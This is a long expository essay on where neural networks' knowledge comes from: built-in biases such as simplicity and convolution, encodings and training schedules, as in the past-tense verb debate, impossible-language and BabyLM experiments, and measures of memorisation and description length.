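One explanation is that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) tested this by repeatedly giving a small network random weights and checking which function it computed. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) extended this by varying the strength of the preference for simple functions.

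Their main networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights for an untrained ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated its complexity with a standard compression method, which shrinks a string of zeros to almost nothing but hardly shortens a typical random string.

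The random networks produced each simple function far more often than each complex one. The probability of a function with complexity *K* fell roughly in proportion to 2^−*K*, while the number of functions with that complexity grows roughly as 2^*K*. These effects nearly cancel, so the networks produced functions at all levels of complexity about equally often. By contrast, choosing uniformly among all functions would almost always give a complex one.

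To test whether this preference helps a network learn, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve, which works for networks whose units use the tanh function. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted the labels perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference made many more errors when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training labels did no better than guessing.

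Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

This is good evidence that the preference matters in small networks. The evidence from images is less direct. Wider starting weights also led to more errors on MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, but those networks were too large for the researchers to calculate all the probabilities. Wider starting weights may also change more than the preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the success of models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

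Like the number-selective units in untrained networks, the preference for simple functions is present before training, although nobody programmed or intended it.

### Can one bias serve many subjects?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a preference for simplicity is useful in almost every field. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces a given output. Nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's average are so irregular that no program much shorter than the data can produce them. Real datasets are much more regular, and neural networks tend to favour regular outputs.

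Goldblum and colleagues used untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, to generate ten-digit sequences of zeros and ones. The models produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones, and training on text strengthened this tendency. The researchers also took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, predicted well when trained on these, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

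Goldblum and colleagues conclude from this that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem, and that Wolpert's theorem is no reason to tailor a learner to each one. Wolpert had answered similar earlier arguments by pointing out that a prior favouring short programs is still an assumption about which problems will occur. The two positions are compatible, because Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for that assumption and do not claim that a learner can do without one.

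A more serious objection concerns the word "simple". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the length of a description depends on the language. In English, "tasty if hot" is shorter than "tasty if hot and bright". In a language with a single word for "hot and bright" but none for "hot", the second rule could be shorter. They also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule with accurate prediction. The classical theorems instead give better guarantees when the set of rules that a learner may choose from is less flexible. Calling a network's bias a preference for simplicity therefore explains why it works only if we also assume that real data are simple in the same sense.

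*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of network matters less than the choice of language used to encode quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most"). Changing the encoding language can change the order of quantifiers by complexity, but the same quantifiers were harder to learn for both LSTMs and transformers, which are very different kinds of network. Two designs are a small sample, and they could share a bias that other designs lack.

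Simplicity can also mislead a learner. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a simple solution that appears to solve a hard problem probably depends on a superficial feature of the training data. For example, a network might identify cows by the grass behind them and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

### Convolution and transformers

In image recognition, researchers can compare a design with a particular built-in assumption to one that mostly has to learn it. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. In a 28-by-28-pixel image like the digit reader's, a 5-by-5-pixel detector fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and the network uses the same 25 weights, plus one further number, in all of them. If it learns to detect a vertical stroke on the left, it can immediately detect one on the right. The digit reader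 has separate weights for every pixel, so it would have to learn the two cases separately.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and can combine information from any patch with information from any other. It processes all patches with the same weights, so it has some spatial structure built in. But it has to learn from data which patches are near each other and how much that matters.

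Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced this design in 2020. When they trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. They then trained larger versions on 303 million images and adapted them to ImageNet. The best vision transformer identified 88.55% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images.

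Goldblum and colleagues report a similar pattern. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better than a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000 images, but worse on the larger ImageNet. When they combined the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, the combination did well on both datasets, so a builder doesn't have to choose a design based on the amount of data.

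Altered copies of existing images can also substitute for built-in structure. Within months of the first vision transformer, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer that reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet without any extra photographs. Their techniques included training on altered copies of the images, such as crops and mirror images. If a cropped photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", the network can learn that the dog's exact position doesn't matter. The researchers still supplied an assumption about position, but they did so through the data rather than the architecture.

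It is also uncertain how much convolution hurts performance when data are plentiful. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4% on ImageNet, matching vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. These results suggest that the built-in assumption, which clearly helps when images are scarce, need not do much harm when they are abundant.

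Most recent work has nevertheless moved towards transformers. The largest model in Meta's DINOv3 family, released in 2025, is a vision transformer with seven billion weights, trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The family also includes smaller convolutional networks, which Meta trained to imitate the large model. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks had largely given way to designs with less built-in structure.

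### When a bias amounts to knowledge

A learner cannot generalize beyond its data without a bias, and that bias does not come from those data. This does not necessarily mean that all its knowledge beyond the data was built in.

The oatmeal example shows where this goes wrong. The heat-biased learner started with a probability of 0.25 for "tasty if hot". A learner with a more general bias gives equal preference to all the rules in which taste depends on a single feature. There are six such rules (tasty if hot, tasty if cold, and so on), and each gets a prior of 0.125. The other 250 rules get 0.001 each. After the original six results, this learner's probability for the heat rule is 0.125/0.128, or about 0.977, which is slightly higher than the heat-biased learner's.

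If the smelly bowls among the six had been tasty and the others not, the general learner would give "tasty if smelly" the same probability, 0.977. The heat-biased learner would have to discard the rule it is biased towards, and because it assigns equal probability to all the others, it would give each untried kind a 50% chance of being tasty. The general learner has the same bias in both cases, so its knowledge that heat matters, or that smell does, must come from the bowls. The argument is mistaken because what a learner needs in order to acquire knowledge is different from the knowledge it acquires.

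The conclusion is much closer to the truth for the heat-biased learner, which had singled out heat before trying any oatmeal. The six results only confirmed its guess. If its prior for the heat rule had been 1, no result could have lowered that probability. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method whose code already contains the answers to the test. They prove that an ideal learner, which favours whatever has a short description given the information it already has, can do much worse than another method only if the other method's code contains further information about the data. No computer could run this ideal learner, but the result gives a clear meaning to the complaint that a program had the answers built in.

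A general bias seems to be knowledge too, since the expectation that taste depends on one feature is a claim about oatmeal. So the general learner did have some knowledge built in, but this knowledge does not include the fact that heat matters.

Convolution is a real example of this. Its designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it appears, which is a substantial fact about photographs, but they did not build in what a dog looks like. Goldblum and colleagues mention a vision model, close to the best of its time, whose design takes only 280 characters of code, excluding a standard software library. That is probably too few to describe a dog. The same network would learn to recognise fractures instead of dogs if it were trained on X-rays instead of photographs of animals. Its convolutional layers would still detect the same patterns in every part of the image,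 even if a shadow meant one thing in the lung and another in the hand.

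## Structure hidden in encodings and training text: the case of language

Designers can build knowledge into a network through more than its architecture. They also decide how to represent the subject matter as numbers and in what order to present the examples, and either decision could give the network part of the answer it is supposed to learn. Researchers have argued at length about this in the case of a small network that learned the past tense of English verbs.

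### The past-tense network

Children learning English tend to start with a few very common verbs, most of them irregular, and to use the correct past tenses, such as *came*, *went* and *gave*. Later they make mistakes with some of the same verbs and say *comed* or *camed*. By then they can also add endings to verbs they have never heard. If an experimenter convinces them that *rick* is an action, they will often say that somebody *ricked* yesterday. The mistakes disappear gradually over several years. Many researchers saw the middle stage as evidence that children learn a rule, "add *-ed*", and apply it too widely.

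In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this sequence with a network that contained no such rule. They compared its behaviour to the shape of a honeycomb, which results from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe that shape, but the process that produces it does not contain the rule.

The network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no middle layer. A connection ran from every input unit to every output unit, and all 211,600 weights started at zero. To enter a verb, the researchers converted its sounds into a pattern of active units as follows:

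1. They split the verb into overlapping groups of three sounds. *Came* has the sounds *k*, *A* and *m*, so its groups are #*kA*, *kAm* and *Am*#, where # marks the edge of the word.
2. They described each sound by four features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the speaker makes it at the front or the back of the mouth.
3. They let each unit stand for a combination of three features, one from each sound in a group. One unit, for example, came on for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth. It responded to *came* and also to *bid*.
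4. They "blurred" the result by switching on most of the units that matched the middle feature and only one of the two outer features.

They called these combinations Wickelfeatures, after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who had proposed the groups of three. The researchers kept 460 of the 1,210 possible combinations, mainly by dropping those whose outer features were of different types.

Each output unit summed the weights from its active input units to get *net*, then turned on with probability σ((*net* − θ)/*T*), where σ is the same function as in the digit reader, θ is the unit's threshold and *T* sets how much chance affects the result. Training used a version of the delta rule in which every change to a weight or threshold was +1 or −1.

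A miniature version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why such a network might make the same mistakes as children. Each input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular rule is to keep the first two units and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, until it got each output unit right almost 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten passes the network swapped the 7 in the exception too, because training on the seventeen regular patterns changed the weights in favor of swapping and only the exception changed them the other way. After thirty more passes it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. By 500 passes it was nearly always right.

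In the full experiment, the network likewise began with a few very common verbs, training on ten of them, eight irregular, for ten passes. The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. Performance immediately dropped on the common irregular verbs but not on the common regular ones. For about twenty passes, forms such as *gived* were stronger than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

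The final test used 86 verbs that were not in the training data. The network got over 90% of the output features right but was less accurate at producing whole words. The researchers gave each candidate word a strength between 0 and 1 and counted any word above 0.2 as a response. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only response. For 12 more it was one of several, for six all the responses were wrong, and for the last six (including *jump* and *soak*) there was no response. The network also produced *wept* and *clung*, which were not in its training data, alongside *weeped* and *clinged*. Some of its answers were bizarre, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail*.

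### What the encoding contained

Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (1988) that networks like this one have built-in representations based on linguistic rules, along with arbitrary devices that make them mimic the effect of rules. They called these devices TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes".

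Much in the encoding supports them. The regular ending sounds like *t* in *walked* and like *d* in *jogged*, depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate for the sound before it, and the encoding includes this vibration as a feature. The ending goes at the edge of the word, and 200 of the 460 units respond to a word edge. Rumelhart and McClelland said they wanted an encoding that would provide a natural basis for generalising from present to past tenses, and they blurred it to make the network generalise faster.

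Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), agreed that the blurring was an outside aid, but their main complaint was that the encoding describes language badly. It cannot distinguish two words of the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), because both break up into the same groups of three sounds. *Slit* and *silt* have no groups in common, even though they sound alike. Worst of all, the network could learn to reverse a word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it could learn to leave the word unchanged, though no human language uses reversal in this way. The two tasks are equally easy because each needs one strong weight from every input unit, and all the weights start at zero.

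The last complaint weakens Lachter and Bever's charge. If the same encoding suits a rule that no language has, it can hardly contain the rule for the English past tense. It does contain a good deal of phonology. It captures which sounds resemble each other, and that a sound's neighbours and its distance from the edge of the word matter. Some help of this kind is unavoidable because, as Pinker and Prince themselves point out, no learner can find a pattern that its encoding leaves out. Similarly, a convolutional network has a built-in assumption about photographs but no built-in description of a dog.

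### What the training schedule contained

The schedule is a more serious problem. Pinker and Prince noticed that the proportion of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the network began to make children's mistakes. In records of children's speech, they found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage. While one child, Eve, was making such mistakes, 43% of the different verbs her parents used were regular. Counting every use of a verb, her parents used irregular verbs about three times as often as regular ones. Pinker and Prince concluded that the network's mistakes came directly from the change in its training data rather than from any process inside it.

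Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but defended it by arguing that children probably learn past tenses only for verbs whose present tense they already know well, and that young children's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince found that this growth did not always come before the mistakes.

The network's dip was also too large. In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues examined the recorded speech of 83 children and found that the children added a regular ending to only about 4% of their irregular past tenses. In the network, the wrong forms temporarily overtook the right ones.

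The experimenters had supplied the timing of the mistakes, which was much of what the model was meant to explain, but the model still had to learn the regular pattern from the verbs. The dip is also weak evidence against mental rules. Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that forms explicit rules, strengthens each one whenever a new verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. That learner would start producing *speaked* for much the same reason as the network.

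In 1993, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman replaced the sudden jump with gradual growth, training a network on a vocabulary that expanded from 20 verbs to 500. The network still added regular endings to some irregular verbs it had previously got right, but these errors were scattered and fairly rare, which is closer to what children do.

### Later networks and the same verbs

Pinker and Prince also thought that the network had failed to learn the past tense. They counted 24 failures among the 72 unseen regular verbs. This count is harsh because it includes 12 verbs for which the network produced the correct form as one of several responses, but even 12 failures would be far too many for an adult. They thought the network failed because nothing in it stands for "any verb stem", regardless of sound. In later experiments, English speakers readily added the regular ending even to odd-sounding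 invented verbs such as *ploamph*.

A related objection is that the network handled past tenses in isolation. The choice between *t* and *d* in *walked* and *jogged* follows the same pattern as the choice between *s* and *z* in *cats* and *dogs*. Separate networks for past tenses and plurals would each have to learn this pattern, so it would be a coincidence that English uses it throughout.

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered both 1988 critiques with a network that used a different encoding of sounds and a larger, more realistic set of verbs. It learned the past tense much better than the original and also learned other verb forms. *The Emergence of Phonology from the Interplay of Speech* describes a model that goes further and has no built-in units for individual sounds, parts of syllables or words. Similarities at these levels develop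 gradually as the model learns, although its designers still had to decide how to encode the incoming speech.

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the task in 2018 with a recurrent network of the kind then common in machine translation. It received each verb as a plain sequence of sound symbols and learned which symbols to treat as similar. After training on most of a list of about 4,000 verbs, it gave the right past tense for 98.9% of the held-out regular verbs. This shows that a network can learn the regular past tense well without Wickelfeatures or a two-stage schedule.

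This kind of network may not learn the way people do. In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained it repeatedly from different random starting weights and had it produce past tenses for invented verbs. The results varied from run to run, and even their average matched people's choices less well than an older rule-based model did. In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns. When the noun ending was predictable from the adjective, a rule-based model and one based on analogy with known words explained GPT-J's choices equally well, but when the ending was less predictable, the analogy model explained them better.

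The wider dispute has never been clearly settled. McClelland and Patterson set out where the two sides disagree in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. On Pinker's account, a separate rule system should appear suddenly in children and apply to all verbs alike, and it should be possible to damage it while leaving memorised forms intact. The network account predicts the opposite in each case. Twenty-five years on, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had won, although they thought the model had shifted research towards the statistics of language.

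### Elman's network

In 1990 Jeffrey Elman described a simple recurrent network with almost no linguistic coding. In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland treat it and the past-tense network as two of the three foundational models of their field.

Elman gave each of 29 words its own input unit, so the code for *dog* was no more like the code for *cat* than like the code for *break*. The network received one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. After each word, it copied the values of its 150 middle units into 150 extra units, which fed back into the middle layer together with the next word. This gave it a memory of earlier words. The training data was 10,000 sentences of two or three words each, strung together without punctuation, and the network went through them six times.

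Elman then averaged the pattern in the middle layer for each word and checked which averages were similar. They fell into two large groups, nouns and verbs. The nouns divided further into living and non-living things, and the living things into people and animals. He then replaced *man* with a new word, *zog*, without training the network any further. The pattern for *zog* resembled the one for *man* because the two words appeared in the same contexts.

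These categories were in the sentences, not in the encoding. Elman had generated the sentences with a program that filled 15 templates from lists of words, and each list was a category, such as nouns for people or verbs of eating. He had therefore specified the categories himself, but the network had no direct access to them and had to reconstruct them from the order of the words.

A later network of Elman's, the one that Clark discusses, failed to learn a grammar from unsorted sentences, which led Elman to think that the training schedule was important. It turned out to matter less than he thought. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks in 1999 and found that they learned well from the full mixture of sentences. Starting with simple sentences often made the results worse.

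Today's language models have much the same task as Elman's network, but they learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes. The text must still be encoded, typically by a separate program that divides it into common sequences of letters before training, so a model may receive *walked* as *walk* and *ed*. The program finds these sequences by counting, without using grammar, but its divisions sometimes match meaningful parts of words.

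### Impossible languages

Pinker and Prince's point about reversal has become a way of testing language models. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in a 2023 newspaper essay that such models tell us little about human language because they learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had already found some evidence for this in 2020, when they showed that recurrent networks learn to match verbs with singular and plural subjects even in text with an unnatural word order.

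Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim directly in 2024. They took about 100 million words of English and made a dozen altered versions, then trained a separate copy of a small GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights, on each. These are simplified examples of the changes:

| Change to the text | Example |
|---|---|
| None | She walks her old brown dog daily |
| Fixed reordering within each block of three words | her She walks dog old brown daily |
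| Full reversal | daily dog brown old her walks She |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | She walk her old brown dog -s daily |

The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model does as well as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words. The models trained on ordinary English reached low perplexities soonest. Those trained on randomly shuffled sentences did worst, and those trained on the other versions fell in between.

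Random shuffling is a weak test because it destroys information and would make prediction harder for any learner. Moving the verb ending is more informative, because the text loses no information and the new counting rule is easy to state. The models learned the ordinary position faster and predicted it more confidently, but the gap was small. They also learned the counting rule fairly well, although no known human language has a rule like it.

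Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that even this comparison is flawed. Linguists generally hold that grammatical rules depend on phrases, not on counting words. The altered language relies on counting, but it also places the ending farther from its verb than English does, and nearby connections might simply be easier for a model to learn. A fair test would compare counting with a phrase-based rule that places the ending at a similar distance.

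Other follow-ups in 2025 went beyond English, with mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on twelve languages from four families. The models mostly learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but they learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues used more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily. Tianyang Xu and colleagues made subtler changes, giving English and Japanese combinations of word order that are rare in the world's languages. Their models often learned these versions more slowly but ended up about as good on some measures.

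Chomsky and his co-authors were therefore wrong to suggest that these models have no preferences. But the preferences are weak, and they don't divide languages along the same lines as human preferences apparently do. Most seem to come from the task of predicting the next word, which is easier when the useful clues are close by, and nobody built any of them in as facts about grammar.

### Learning from as much text as a child hears

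Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, whereas GPT-3 learned from roughly 300 billion words and pieces of words. In the BabyLM challenge, held annually since 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The standard training text includes a good deal of transcribed speech and children's books.

One of its main tests measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "These dogs bark" and "These dogs barks". GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million. Individual people agreed with the expected answers about 89% of the time. A model can evidently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

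But it does not learn that text the way a child would. The organisers found that entries trained with more computing power generally scored higher, and some of the best made a great many passes through their data. The 2025 rules limited entries to ten passes.

The test also mixes easy and hard points of grammar. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues examined a well-known hard one in 2023. To turn "The dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the main verb and ask "Is the dog that can swim hungry?" A simpler rule would move the first suitable verb and give "Can the dog that swim is hungry?", an error children hardly ever make. The researchers trained two kinds of network on about 8.5 million words of speech to children. Both learned to predict the text well, but the new questions they formed fitted the simpler, incorrect rule better.

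A bias might make up for the shortage of data, and Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) found a way to build one into a neural network. They began with a Bayesian model whose prior favours patterns that can be described briefly using a few operations, such as joining sequences, repeating them, or placing one inside another of the same kind. They drew some 25,000 artificial languages, each a set of strings of symbols, from this prior. The network was trained to learn these languages one after another from a few examples each. After each language, the researchers' program adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster.

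The resulting weights contained the prior in a form the network could use. Starting from these weights, the network learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples about as well as the Bayesian model did, which it could not do from random weights. It also took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model could take days. After training on millions of words of speech to children, it predicted English slightly better than the network that had started from random weights.

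This built-in structure does not appear in the architecture, the encoding or the English text. It is not knowledge of English, since none of the practice languages was English. But the improvement on real speech was small, so the experiment is better evidence that researchers can install such a bias than that learning English requires it.

### Do language models count against innate grammar?

Many linguists think that children are born with constraints specific to grammar. One of their main arguments is that the speech children hear is too limited to determine the grammar they end up with. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute this approach. These models have no built-in grammar, but they produce fluent and almost always grammatical text, including kinds of sentences that supposedly could not be learned from examples.

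Roni Katzir replied the same year that the models are poor theories of human language because they need far more data than children and do not explain why the world's languages resemble each other as much as they do. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz added that a system can reproduce behaviour without explaining the mechanism that produces it in people.

Piantadosi's argument is strongest against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without innate grammatical knowledge. If a general learner does so, that claim is false, however unlike a child the learner is. The objection about the quantity of training data is also somewhat weaker since the BabyLM results, though these involve written text and repeated passes through it. But showing that such learning is possible does not show that children learn this way. They might have innate grammar even if a different learner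 can manage without it, just as some birds inherit their songs while others learn theirs.

Failures are hard to interpret too. The networks that chose the wrong rule for questions lacked a bias that children apparently have. That bias could be specific to grammar or a general preference for nested structure, like the one McCoy and Griffiths installed. Children also see what people are talking about and have reasons to ask questions, whereas the networks had only transcripts.

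### Changing one ingredient at a time

These disputes suggest a practical test for hidden structure. If a model's knowledge may have come from the encoding, the training schedule or a particular part of the text, researchers can change that factor, retrain the model and see whether the knowledge still appears.

Later networks learned regular past tenses from plain sequences of sounds and without a sudden jump in regular verbs, so this learning did not depend on the 1986 network's encoding or training schedule. The size and timing of that network's mistakes, however, changed with the schedule. In 2024, Zébulon Goriely and colleagues converted the BabyLM text into a continuous stream of speech sounds, with no spaces between words. The language model trained on it did only slightly worse on tests of language understanding, so most of its knowledge cannot have depended on spelling or on the spaces.

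Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald changed the training text itself, also in 2024. They removed every example of the unusual English pattern in "a beautiful five days", where *a* comes before a plural noun. Models trained on the remaining text still gave the pattern a higher probability than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further experiments suggest that the models had generalised from related phrases left in the text, such as "a few days".

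Passing the test shows only that the result didn't depend on the ingredient that was changed. A new encoding may provide the same help in another form. Kirov and Cotterell's network, for instance, didn't use Wickelfeatures, but it still received each word already divided into separate sounds.

Failing this test does not prove that there was a hidden answer either. If an encoding gave each verb an arbitrary number, no learner could work out the past tense of a new verb, because the numbers would carry no information about sound. Researchers can distinguish useful evidence from a hidden answer by keeping the suspect ingredient and changing the rule to be learned. If an encoding lets a network learn many different rules, including unnatural ones, it does not contain any one of them.

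### Text that speakers have already organised

Even a model that passed every such test would have learned from text that was structured before training began. Speakers put adjectives next to nouns and reuse the same endings, which is why some people are tempted to regard language as a kind of programming language for models.

The organisation of text is not "pre-programmed" in most senses of the word, though. More accurately, the model recovers an organisation that people produced and mostly cannot describe. Speakers follow the rules of grammar without writing them down, and grammar books make up only a tiny part of the training data (and hardly any of the speech that children hear). The writers were not aiming to teach a machine, and the model does not have the knowledge before training. The text helps determine what the model learns, but so do the images that train a digit reader.

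One complication is that languages have been shaped by the people who learn them. In 2008 Simon Kirby and colleagues asked volunteers to learn random made-up names for pictures of moving coloured shapes. Each volunteer's answers, including mistakes, were then taught to the next volunteer. After ten rounds the names had become much easier to learn. When the researchers removed names that applied to more than one picture, the surviving names developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, although no volunteer had set out to design such a system.

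If real languages developed in a similar way, human text carries traces of human biases, and a model can benefit from those biases without having them. Its success would then be weaker evidence that learning a language requires no special biases, because earlier learners may have fitted the language to their own. When new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s, the children had no shared sign language. They created one within a few years, and younger children then made it more systematic. A model trained on English, by contrast, only has to learn an existing language that generations of children have made learnable.

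## How much structure comes from the data

The training program for the digit reader is 74 lines long, and the 23,860 weights it produces fill about 95 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The gap is much wider for larger models such as GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while the code that trains such a model is tiny by comparison. This difference in size does not by itself show that nearly everything in the weights came from the data.

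A short program has no room for thousands of separate facts, so if a model contains them, they must have come from elsewhere. But comparing the size of the program with the size of the weights is a poor measure of how much the designers built in. The digit reader's random starting weights also filled 95 kilobytes, and they held no information about digits. A short program can also have a strong bias. One that answers "tasty if hot" whatever the data is as biased as any learner could be, yet it is shorter than a program that learns. Program length also depends on the programming language and on how much work is left to existing software.

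### Description length

A better approach is to count the bits (zeros and ones) needed to describe the data. The description length of something is the number of bits in a description from which a reader could recover it exactly. If a model gives an outcome probability *p*, the best code spends log₂(1/*p*) bits on it, so an outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an outcome with probability 1/4 costs two. Good predictions therefore make for short descriptions. The reader also needs the model, so for data *x* and a model *H* the total is

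L(*H*) + log₂ 1/P(*x* | *H*),

where L(*H*) is the number of bits that describe the model.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses. A model that treats the coin as fair needs 1,000 bits to encode the tosses. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 needs 469 bits, plus about 10 bits to state the number 900, for a total of about 479. The 10 bits describe a pattern, and the 469 bits describe the order of the tosses, which nobody could have predicted.

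It is harder to say how many bits a neural network takes to describe. Listing every weight overstates the answer, and the same model can be short under one code and long under another, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Coding by successive prediction, also known as prequential coding, gets around the problem:

1. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks.
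2. The sender encodes the first item of data using the network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it.
3. Both train their networks on that item in exactly the same way.
4. They repeat this with each further item until the data run out.

The receiver ends up with all the data and a copy of the trained network without being sent any weights. The number of bits sent is the sum of log₂ 1/P_*i*(*z_i*), where P_*i* is the network's prediction just before it trains on item *z_i*, plus a little for the architecture, the training method and the random start. A very simple learner is enough for the coin. If it always gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), the total is about 474 bits.

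### Memorised detail

A model can shorten the description of its training data by learning a pattern or by storing particular items. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two. They count a passage as memorised to the extent that having the model makes the passage cheaper to describe. But a model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have worked them out. They therefore bring in a reference model, which stands for the general pattern in the data, and count only what the trained model saves beyond it:

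memorised bits = bits to describe *x* given the reference model − bits to describe *x* given both models.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings that had no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A program picked each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. A model could encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only if it had stored some of that string. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for nearly 36,000 complete strings. On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra space went unused.

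With real text, the models at first memorised passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could finish it. Models trained on very little text could finish every training passage. When models were trained on a great deal of text, their success rate on training passages fell to almost exactly their rate on passages they had never seen, so the successes came from general patterns. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, and a passage that appears thousands of times in ordinary training text is much easier to memorise.

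Other estimates of capacity are lower than roughly 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits from a similar experiment with random labels. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store only 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text, which is nearly 2,000 times as much. Unless capacity behaves very differently in large models, that model cannot have stored more than a small part of the text word for word.

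A model can also learn from data without storing any of them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes experiments with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished language model. After one adapter was trained on a large set of random strings, each of those strings still took at least 704 bits to encode using the model's predictions. Yet the adapter reduced the number of bits needed for random strings outside the training set from 1,068 to about 840. The original model gave high probability to something like ordinary text, so it predicted random strings worse than blind guessing would, and the adapter had begun to correct this.

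### Epiplexity

Capacity is a limit on storage, measured with meaningless data. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure reusable structure, so they defined epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

The exact definition uses description length. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*. Let P* be the one that minimises

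|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(*X*)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The epiplexity S_T(*X*) is the length of P*. The other term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(*X*), the part that remains unpredictable. For the bent coin, leaving aside the fixed cost of writing any program at all, the two parts are roughly 10 bits and 469 bits.

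Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, because no program describes it better than a very short one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. A sequence that repeats 01 forever also has almost none. Data have high epiplexity when they are partly predictable, but only by a long program.

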